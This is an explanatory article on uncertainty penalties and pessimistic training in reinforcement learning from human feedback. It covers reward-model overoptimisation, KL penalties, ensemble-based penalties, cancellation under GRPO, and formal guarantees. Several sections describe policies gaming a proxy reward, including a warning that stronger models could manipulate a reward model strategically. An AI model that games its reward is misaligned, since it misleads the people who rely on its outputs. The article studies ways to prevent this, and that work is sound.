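# Uncertainty penalties and conservative learning when outputs cannot be verified

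## What is an uncertainty penalty, and when does a learner need one?

An uncertainty penalty is an amount that a training procedure subtracts from a score when the score may be wrong. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system produces outputs, receives a score, or reward, for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This works well when the score measures what the designers want. Often the score is only an estimate, and a system trained hard enough to maximize an estimate tends to produce outputs whose estimated scores are too high. The penalty reduces the incentive to produce such outputs. Researchers use "pessimism" or "conservatism" for the general practice of choosing by a low estimate of the reward instead of the best guess.

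Suppose a laboratory trains a language model to write one-page summaries of research papers for staff who will never read the papers themselves. The staff want summaries that are accurate and cover what matters, and that quality is the true reward, r. The laboratory cannot observe r during training, because judging a summary means reading the paper, and nobody has time to do that for every summary. So the laboratory pays readers to judge a few thousand summaries and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements on all the others. The reward model's output is the proxy reward, r̂. The model that writes the summaries is the policy, π, which assigns a probability to each possible summary y of a paper x.

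Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did much the same with posts from the forum Reddit. Their labellers saw two summaries of a post and picked the better one. The reward model gave each summary a number, and training adjusted the numbers until the gap between them predicted the labellers' choice. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary. The researchers then trained a policy to raise that number. It started as a copy of a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries, the reference policy π_ref, and it paid a charge for departing from it. The full reward for a summary was

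r̂(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The logarithm's average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, so this term is called the KL penalty. If the trained policy writes some summary ten times as often as the reference policy did, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 that summary loses 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training, which is already a rough precaution against wrong scores.

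### Tasks with and without a verifier

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer, as a proof checker does for proofs and a test suite does for code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games as areas where this is possible. Using such a program removes reward-model error, but a wrong answer can still pass the check, as when faulty code satisfies weak tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to make verifiable. Developers therefore use both checkers and reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a learned reward model for tasks that no checker covers.

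Summarizing research is mostly an uncheckable task. A program could compare a figure in the summary with the figure in the paper, but it could not check whether the summary gives a limitation the right weight. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that without a ground truth, a reward model cannot distinguish a plausible invention from a valid step using the text alone.

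Training with a score can produce better summaries than training a model only to imitate good ones. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation treats an invented fact and a different choice of synonym as the same kind of deviation, and that it copies weak examples along with strong ones. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with a feedback-based score to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

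### Overoptimisation

The reward model has errors, and training exploits them. The larger reward model in the Reddit study was biased towards length. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. This bias does little harm on ordinary summaries, but a policy in training is rewarded for needless length just as it is for better coverage, and nothing in the procedure separates the two. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised increasingly hard against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

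Measuring overoptimisation takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of those labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and tracked the gold score as they did so. Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

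The gold score climbed, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so at twice the ideal distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from runs with N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at N = 60,000. Bigger reward models and more data gave higher peaks. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

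Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true reward to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops holding. They do so because ordinary noise in the score does not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then the true reward would keep rising, on average half as fast as the proxy. Errors caused by unfamiliar outputs occur on particular kinds of output, so a penalty can target them.

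Their result on the KL penalty supports the same conclusion. Whatever the penalty's weight, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that other training settings might change this. Because a KL penalty measures only distance, it penalises the summariser as much for making a plain summary ten times more likely as for doing the same with a bizarre one that the reward model has no basis for judging.

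Fresh labels would help more. On the same fitted curve, splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b d log k to the final gold score, provided the constants stay the same. The summariser's laboratory has no readers to spare for that. Collecting more labels at the outset increases the gain only slowly. In the idealised model that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely fit the predicted dependence on M. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Dropping the reward model and training the policy directly on the comparisons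 does not help either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fits those methods too.

The gold-model design cannot measure any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

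### Two kinds of doubt

A score can be uncertain because the reward model lacks information or because the judgements themselves vary. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, which here includes disagreement between people. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

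The summariser can face both kinds of uncertainty. The uncertainty is epistemic if the policy starts writing summaries made up almost entirely of equations and no reader has ever judged one like that. If readers have judged hundreds of similar summaries and split evenly because half of them like the caveats up front, it is aleatoric. Such disagreement is normal; in the Reddit study, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

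The penalty should mainly track epistemic uncertainty. When readers disagree but the reward model has learned from many of their judgements, its estimate of the average judgement may be quite accurate. A penalty would then have no inflated score to correct and would only steer the policy away from contested material. When the reward model has learned from few relevant judgements, its score may be far too high, and optimisation will push the policy towards the outputs it overrates. A standard reward model's score doesn't show where this is likely because, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, the model outputs a single number and neglects the uncertainty that comes from finite data.

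There is a case for penalizing disagreement between annotators too. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses both the spread between models and the spread between annotators, treating disagreement between annotators as a sign that the goal is ambiguous. This seems reasonable when averaging conflicting opinions gives a result nobody wants, though it addresses a different problem from a mistaken estimate. The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, observes that error from an unsuitable type of model counts as aleatoric under some definitions and epistemic under others.

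More data also does not always reduce uncertainty that comes from "lack of knowledge". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. Every training example comes from the first, where the labels are coin flips. The labels in the second depend on a hidden fact that the coin flips give no information about. A single example from the second region would remove the uncertainty there, but a million more from the first would not reduce it. In the laboratory's case, further judgements of ordinary summaries may do nothing to reduce the uncertainty about the ones full of equations, so somebody has to read a few of those.

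### The penalised objective

Let u(x, y) be an uncertainty estimate, a number meant to say how wrong r̂ may be for summary y of paper x. One common choice is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Training with an uncertainty penalty looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r̂(x, y) − λ u(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over papers and over the summaries that the policy writes for them. The penalty weight λ sets how strongly uncertainty counts against a summary, and λ = 0 gives back ordinary training with a KL penalty. The two charges can come apart. The reference policy may often write summaries in a field that no labeller ever covered, which makes them cheap in KL and expensive in u. A phrasing that the reference policy rarely used may be one that the reward model judges well.

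This example uses three candidate summaries of one paper, with made-up scores. The reference policy writes all three equally often, so the KL penalty favours none of them. Summary A paraphrases the abstract. Summary B adds the study's main limitation. Summary C claims a breakthrough, in a style absent from the labelled data.

| Summary | Proxy reward r̂ | Uncertainty u | r̂ − λu, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
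| A | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 9.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Without the penalty, C wins by a point and a half. With λ = 1, B wins and C comes last. C still wins for any λ below 0.5, and the bland summary A wins for any λ above 2, so λ needs careful calibration. C may actually be the best of the three summaries, in which case the penalty has left the staff with a worse one. Using the penalty assumes that, among outputs with high scores and thin evidence, inflated scores are common enough to justify caution.

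### Where the idea comes from

Uncertainty penalties build on the confidence bound, which statisticians used long before language models existed. A confidence bound uses a limited sample to give a range that very probably contains the true value, and a cautious learner can judge each option by the worst value in that range. In *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, Maurer and Pontil (2009) turned this into a learning rule that picks the predictor with the lowest average error plus λ√(V/n), where V is the variance of its errors over n examples. They acknowledge that a high-variance estimate is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but justify the penalty by showing that it can speed up learning. If the best predictor has no variance, the excess error under their rule shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they give an example where the excess error from minimizing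 average error alone shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

Robust optimisation leads to a similar formula. It selects the choice that does best against an imagined opponent who sets the unknown facts, within limits. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reward models. The opponent can lower the reward but is penalised for departing from what the reward model's own uncertainty supports. When that uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the worst case is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is r̂ − λu with the variance as u.

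The subtraction became a training method in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions out. An agent that can act will take an action it overrates, get a poor result and correct itself. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche explain in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an offline agent gets no such feedback, so actions missing from the data keep their inflated values. The summariser is in the same position once its readers stop giving feedback. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained policies inside a learned simulation of the environment and replaced the reward r with r − λu, where u stood for the simulation's possible error at each step. Their penalty addressed uncertainty about how the environment would respond. A language model's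 environment is just the text so far plus the next word, so, as Hahami and colleagues note, the uncertainty is about the reward instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, warned that this use requires far better uncertainty estimates than exploration does. Estimates that are too large impede learning, and estimates that are too small let the policy exploit the errors.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, had described the same idea four years earlier, without the formula. In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included "conservative concepts" among its eight research problems. In its example, a system is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. It might make an extremely tiny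 one, because tiny ones are cheap and its learned concept does not exclude them. The concept should exclude such edge cases, but if it is so narrow that only the original 10,000 screwdrivers qualify, the system can make nothing. One suggestion was to accept only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers given the data. This requires a measure of ambiguity, which u provides in the penalised objective.

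Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative" describes a single natural property of concepts. They were more confident that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system fails to come up with a particular strategy. This standard is hard for an uncertainty penalty to meet, because u is itself an estimate, and a strong enough optimiser can look for summaries where r̂ is too high and u is too low.

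## How does the penalty slow optimisation?

An uncertainty penalty changes the final policy that training settles on. That policy is usually closer to the reference policy, and the penalty most strongly discourages outputs for which the reward model's estimates are most uncertain. The penalty mostly doesn't slow optimisation in the sense of making the policy move less at each training step or take longer to settle.

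### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, derive for λ = 1. For any λ, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp[(r̂(x, y) − λu(x, y)) / β] / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all summaries of paper x add up to one. The formula takes the reference policy's probability for a summary and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the penalised score. The uncertainty penalty contributes exp(−λu/β) to that factor. With β = 1 and λ = 1, a summary with u = 4 keeps less than 2% of the weight it would otherwise have, and one with u = 0.5 keeps 61%. Dividing by Z(x) then passes the lost probability to the summaries with less uncertainty.

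The table below applies the formula to the three summaries from the previous section: the plain paraphrase A (score 7.0, uncertainty 0.5), the fuller summary B (8.0 and 1.0) and the unfamiliar "breakthrough" summary C (9.5 and 4.0). The last column replaces the uncertainty penalty with a stronger KL penalty.

| | Reference policy | β = 1, λ = 0 | β = 1, λ = 1 | β = 1.87, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
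| A | 33% | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| B | 33% | 17% | 55% | 26% |
| C | 33% | 77% | 12% | 58% |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The uncertainty penalty cuts C from 77% to 12% and makes B the most likely summary. It also brings the policy closer to the reference. The stronger KL penalty brings the policy exactly as close, but C remains the favourite. The formula shows why. Since the reference policy writes B and C equally often,

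log [π*(C) / π*(B)] = (1.5 − 3λ) / β.

Changing β makes this number larger or smaller but can never change its sign. Raising λ above 0.5 does.

The KL penalty also makes the effect gradual. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that without a KL penalty, the best policy always writes the single highest-scoring output. Their example is a reward for safety, which a system can maximise by never answering. If there were only an uncertainty penalty, the best policy would jump from always writing C to always writing B as λ passed 0.5.

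### A toy model of the distance

The exact solution describes the policy at the end of training, but not how it gets there. A toy model can illustrate the path, though its numbers are made up. It reduces the whole policy to its distance d from the reference policy, which is again the square root of the KL divergence.

Suppose the proxy reward rises by a·d as the policy moves away. The KL penalty costs k·d², with k in the role of β, because the KL divergence is d². Suppose also that average uncertainty grows as c·d², so that the uncertainty penalty costs λc·d². Training then raises

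a·d − (k + λc)·d²,

and stops where the slope, a − 2(k + λc)·d, reaches zero. That happens at d = a / (2(k + λc)). With a = 1 and k = 0.1, raising λc from 0 to 0.15 moves the stopping point from 5 to 2.

If each training step up this curve is 0.1 times the slope, the first step covers a distance of 0.1 with or without the penalty, because the penalty has no slope at d = 0. After five steps, the unpenalised policy has reached 0.48 and the penalised one 0.45. The unpenalised run takes 149 steps to cover 95% of the distance to its optimum, while the penalised run takes 59. The penalty therefore hardly slows the early steps, and training converges sooner because the optimum is closer.

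Whether stopping at 2 is better than stopping at 5 depends on the true reward. Suppose it follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, with coefficients that give d(1 − 0.25d). This curve peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls to −1.25 at d = 5, so the unpenalised policy ends up worse than the reference policy, which scores zero. The penalty in this example stops the policy exactly at the peak, but in this model a moderately wrong penalty would lose little reward. With λc twice as large, the policy stops at 1.25 and gets 0.86, and with λc half as large, it stops at 2.86 and gets 0.82.

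Some evidence supports the shape of the first term. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line fitted their best-of-N data poorly. They also found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows at a roughly steady rate, as it does early in the toy model.

The assumption that uncertainty grows with d² is less secure. It implies that small moves add almost no uncertainty, which is plausible if the reward model learned from outputs like the reference policy's. But if the highest-scoring outputs are doubtful from the start, average uncertainty will rise in proportion to d. A penalty of 0.6·d would also move the stopping point from 5 to 2, but it would shrink the first step from 0.1 to 0.04, and training would need 149 steps again. The three summaries are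 a case like this. At the start of training, C scores 1.3 points above the average of the three without the penalty and 0.8 points below it with λ = 1, so the penalty makes even the first update lower C's probability instead of raising it. How much the penalty slows the early steps therefore depends on how close the doubtful outputs are to the reference policy.

### From an ensemble to a single reward

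So far u has been a given number. Hahami and colleagues start from a whole distribution p of rewards that an output might deserve, such as the scores that the members of an ensemble give it, and derive the single number that should replace r̂. Their imagined opponent swaps p for another distribution Q with lower rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

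r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and divides by C = E_p[exp(−r/β)], so that the probabilities add up to one. For this Q, log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C. Averaging over Q and multiplying by β gives a cost of −E_Q[r] − β log C. The term −E_Q[r] cancels the average reward in the total, which leaves

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

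In the best policy, a single reward model with score r would multiply an output's probability by exp(r/β). Averaging an ensemble's scores multiplies the probability by the geometric mean of its members' factors. The effective reward uses their harmonic mean instead, which one or two small factors can lower substantially.

Expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

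where μ is the mean of the distribution, σ² its variance and κ₃ a measure of how lopsided it is. Three common ways of scoring with an ensemble follow from this:

- When β is very large, only μ remains, so the effective reward is the ensemble's mean.
- As β approaches zero, the opponent can move all the probability to the worst case for almost nothing, so the effective reward is the ensemble's minimum.
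- Keeping the first two terms gives the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). For a normal distribution all the later terms are zero, which is why the formula is exact there.

The value λ = 1/(2β) assumes that the same β sets how far the policy may move from the reference policy and how far the opponent may move from p. Hahami and colleagues make the two weights equal for simplicity, and say that they need not be. If the opponent's weight is c times the policy's, λ becomes 1/(2cβ). With equal weights, the exponent in the best policy is μ/β − σ²/(2β²), so halving β doubles the score term and quadruples the uncertainty term. A laboratory that relaxed its KL penalty would therefore also make its policy more cautious about uncertain outputs.

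Suppose ten reward models score a summary. Eight give it 2 and two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the sample variance is 1.6.

| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

At β = 1, the opponent raises the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 83%. This lowers the average score to −0.50 but adds 0.93, for a total of 0.43. The variance formula is not cautious enough here because it ignores the long tail of low scores. At β = 0.25, the formula is far too cautious and gives −1.80, which is below the score of every model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over those scores could justify such a value. In this example, that happens whenever β is below one third. They still recommend the variance formula as the default, because a handful of models is too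 few to estimate the later terms well.

Their paper also contains an argument against pessimism. Averaging over the possible rewards, with no opponent, gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. For a normal distribution this is the mean *plus* σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes an output more attractive. For the ten models above, the result is 1.79 at β = 1. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to lower a reward. The reason has to be that optimisation tends to select outputs whose reward the model overestimates, and the opponent represents this effect.

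### When the penalty cancels out

Subtracting the same amount from the score of every summary of a paper does not change the best policy, because Z(x) shrinks by the same factor as every numerator. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) gives this as a general property of the KL-penalised objective. The penalty can therefore change the best policy only if uncertainty differs between outputs for the same prompt. If a paper comes from a field that no labeller covered, all its summaries may be about equally doubtful, and the penalty will then have almost no effect even though the reward model is least reliable on such papers.

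A widely used training method cancels even more. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Here is what happens to three outputs with rewards 3, 2 and 1:

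| Change | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Subtract 0.8 from all three | 2.2, 1.2, 0.2 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Halve all three | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Subtract 1.5 from the first only | 1.5, 2, 1 | 0, 1.22, −1.22 |

Subtracting the mean cancels the subtraction, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on simulating online shoppers, proves that this holds for any group. A penalty therefore also cancels if u rises or falls linearly with the score, provided the penalised scores keep their order.

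Dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm. Rewards of 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99 produce the same advantages as rewards of 3, 2 and 1, even though the 0.01 differences may be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs on tasks without a verifier, where a learned reward model gave the scores. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

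Prompt-level uncertainty therefore has to enter somewhere else. Matrenok and colleagues encountered the same cancellation when they tried to shift training effort towards harder problems, and describe three ways to avoid it. Suppose a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 represents how far to trust the reward model on prompt x.

1. Training can multiply the advantages by w(x) after the standardisation. With w = 0.5, the advantages above become 0.61, 0 and −0.61.
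2. It can multiply the rewards by w(x) and leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the handling of the standard deviation, and not the subtraction of the mean, as what changes the objective.
3. It can give each prompt its own KL weight, β/w(x), which keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on doubtful prompts. This requires a KL penalty, and many GRPO runs have none.

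Matrenok and colleagues worked on mathematics and code with checkable answers, so they did not test whether these remedies help with an uncertain reward model. Without a KL penalty, w(x) also has to differ between prompts. Gao and colleagues note that Adam, a standard algorithm for turning gradients into updates, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so a discount shared by all prompts would probably cancel out again.

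Uncertainty about particular outputs still affects learning in GRPO, but the same penalty weight can have different effects in different groups, because the method divides the penalty and the rest of the reward by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting 0.15 from the top output barely matters when the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, but reverses the order of the top two when they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a related problem when they gave outputs that admit uncertainty a fixed reward between those for wrong and right answers. Admitting uncertainty earned a negative advantage in groups with mostly right answers and dominated in groups with mostly wrong ones. On mathematics, a fixed reward of 0.5 or more led the weaker of two models to express uncertainty every time, while the stronger model almost never did.

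Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply uncertainty to the advantage of each output instead of to its reward. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. They multiply each advantage by a reliability weight,

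signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that output),

where the noise variance comes from how wide a range the reward model gives for the output's score. The weight of the long answer drops to nearly zero.

I think subtraction would work better in this case. The weight is never negative, so at best training ignores the long answer. The group's mean stays at 9, so the good answer keeps its negative advantage. Subtracting 14 points from the long answer would lower the mean to 5.5 and put the good answer above it. But the weights work better than subtraction when all of a prompt's outputs are equally noisy, because Pan and colleagues' formula then shrinks every advantage by the same proportion and the prompt counts for less. Pan and colleagues tested only how well the reward model predicts scores, and left training a policy this way to future work.

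The penalty can also cancel in a similar way when training compares two outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Houliston and colleagues show that subtracting u in DPO leaves only the difference between the two outputs' uncertainties, so a pair of equally uncertain outputs keeps its full weight in training. They prefer to multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks as u grows. This also has a weakness, because comparisons do not fix where zero lies on the reward scale, and shrinking a negative reward towards zero raises it.

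### Other ways of holding training back

Halving the learning rate in the toy model doubles the training time, from 149 steps to 299, but leaves the stopping point at 5, so it protects the true reward only if somebody ends the run early. In real training, however, Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes from one update to the next, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, though they do not know why.

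A fixed training budget stops the policy partway along the same path. In the toy model, the unpenalised run takes about 25 steps to reach a distance of 2, where the penalised run settles. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising k from 0.1 to 0.25 also makes the policy stop at 2. Because the model has only one dimension, a budget, a stronger KL penalty and an uncertainty penalty can all end at the same point. They differ in which outputs the policy moves towards, as the three summaries showed.

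*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues against relying on the KL penalty because training still maximises the same faulty reward, only over a smaller region. Even a small region may be unsafe because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a tiny but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

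Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared these kinds of restraint in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger reward model used in place of the true reward. Their method adjusts how much weight each summary gets in training instead of subtracting a penalty. For each summary in a group, it calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the summary's score from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. Summaries that a small change would move get less weight, which can become negative.

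With a 1-billion-parameter policy and β = 0.01, ordinary training with Dr. GRPO reached its best true reward at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined. Even if stopped at that peak, it would have had a lower true reward than the weighted method had at the end of training. The final summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time with the weights and 21% without them. With the weights, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries stayed around 60%, while under ordinary training it fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

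When Ono and colleagues cut β to 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or without the weights. So attention to doubtful outputs did not replace the KL penalty, at least in this setting. The researchers also chose every method's settings using scores from the model that stood in for the truth, and the summariser's laboratory would have no such scores.

Staying close to the reference policy is not always necessary, however. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) built caution into the reward model. They trained it further to give low scores to the outputs that best-of-N selected with it, while still fitting the human comparisons. On the Reddit task, best-of-N with this reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, against 32.0% with the original one. They then trained a policy on the cautious reward model without a KL penalty. The policy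 ended up far from the data in KL divergence, and it generally did as well as or better than policies from leading methods that keep a KL penalty. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation against the original reward model might have kept training from reaching that policy.

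## What does a penalised objective guarantee, and on what assumptions?

If the uncertainty estimate is large enough everywhere, choosing by a penalised score comes with a guarantee, and the proof takes three steps. Suppose that for every summary y of a paper, the reward model's error is at most u(y), so that |r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ u(y). Let ŷ be the summary with the highest r̂ − u, and let y* be the truly best summary. Then:

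- r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ), because the proxy overrates ŷ by at most u(ŷ).
- r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − u(y*), because ŷ has the highest penalised score.
- r̂(y*) − u(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2u(y*), because the proxy underrates y* by at most u(y*).

So the chosen summary is worse than the best one by at most 2u(y*). If we choose by r̂ alone, the same steps give a weaker bound on the loss, which is u(y*) plus the uncertainty of the summary with the highest proxy reward. That uncertainty may be very large, because a summary with a large possible error is most likely to have an inflated score.

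In the earlier example, B scored 8.0 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and C scored 9.5 with an uncertainty of 4.0. If those uncertainties bound the errors, B's true reward lies between 7 and 9, and C's between 5.5 and 13.5. Choosing B therefore guarantees a reward of at least 7, compared with 5.5 for C. But if C's true reward is 13.5, choosing B loses between 4.5 and 6.5 points, which is within the guaranteed limit of 2u(C) = 8. The guarantee is strong only when the reward model's uncertainty about the best summary is small.

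The proof requires only part of this assumption. Overestimates must stay within u for every summary that the optimiser might choose, but underestimates must do so only for y*. With a penalty weight λ, λu replaces u throughout, so raising λ makes the assumption easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee.

The argument also works for a policy trained with a KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues prove a version for reward models learned from human comparisons, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty. With λ = 1, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

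J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 E_π[u] − β KL(π ‖ π̂)

for any comparison policy π. If π is the reference policy, training can cost at most twice the average uncertainty of the reference policy's own outputs. Xiong and colleagues can even reduce that loss to zero, however poor the data, by penalising uncertainty about the gap between the two policies' average rewards. But this penalty applies to the policy as a whole. A penalty on each output is easier to use, because standard training algorithms can take it as part of the reward.

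### When data can supply the bound

The factor of two also appears in offline reinforcement learning, where a system takes many actions in sequence. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove that a pessimistic learner loses at most twice the total penalty along the path that the best policy would take. The bound does not depend on how well the data cover bad paths. They assume that, with high probability, the penalty exceeds the estimation error for every situation and action at once.

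Ignoring uncertainty can lead to bad choices when the data cover some options much better than others. Suppose readers have rated 51 styles of summary. One style has a true average of 1 and 100 ratings, while the other fifty each have a true average of 0 and one rating. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the style with the highest observed average picks one of the fifty worse styles more than 99.9% of the time. Subtracting three standard errors lowers the best style's average by 0.3 and each of the others by 3, and choosing the highest result then picks a worse style less than 1% of the time.

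A margin of three standard errors covers all 51 errors at once only about 87% of the time. Covering them all 99% of the time takes 3.7 standard errors, and doing the same for a million styles would take 5.7. Although the multiplier grows slowly, this method needs ratings for every option, and almost all of a language model's summaries are new and so have no ratings. The learner therefore needs an assumption that connects new outputs to old ones.

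Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, φ. Their penalty is a multiple of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ records which combinations of features the data contain, so the penalty is large for rare combinations. They prove that this penalty satisfies the condition, and that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K if K recorded runs cover the best policy's path well. No method can have a better worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

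Neural networks do not satisfy the linearity assumption. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) show that disagreement within an ensemble estimates Jin's penalty in the linear case. With neural networks, however, penalising uncertainty only on actions in the data did not adequately control the value estimates for other actions. They therefore had to sample such actions from the current policy and train their estimated values downwards, by more where the ensemble disagreed more. This worked well on standard benchmarks, but the proof does not cover it.

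### Stopping before the proxy misleads

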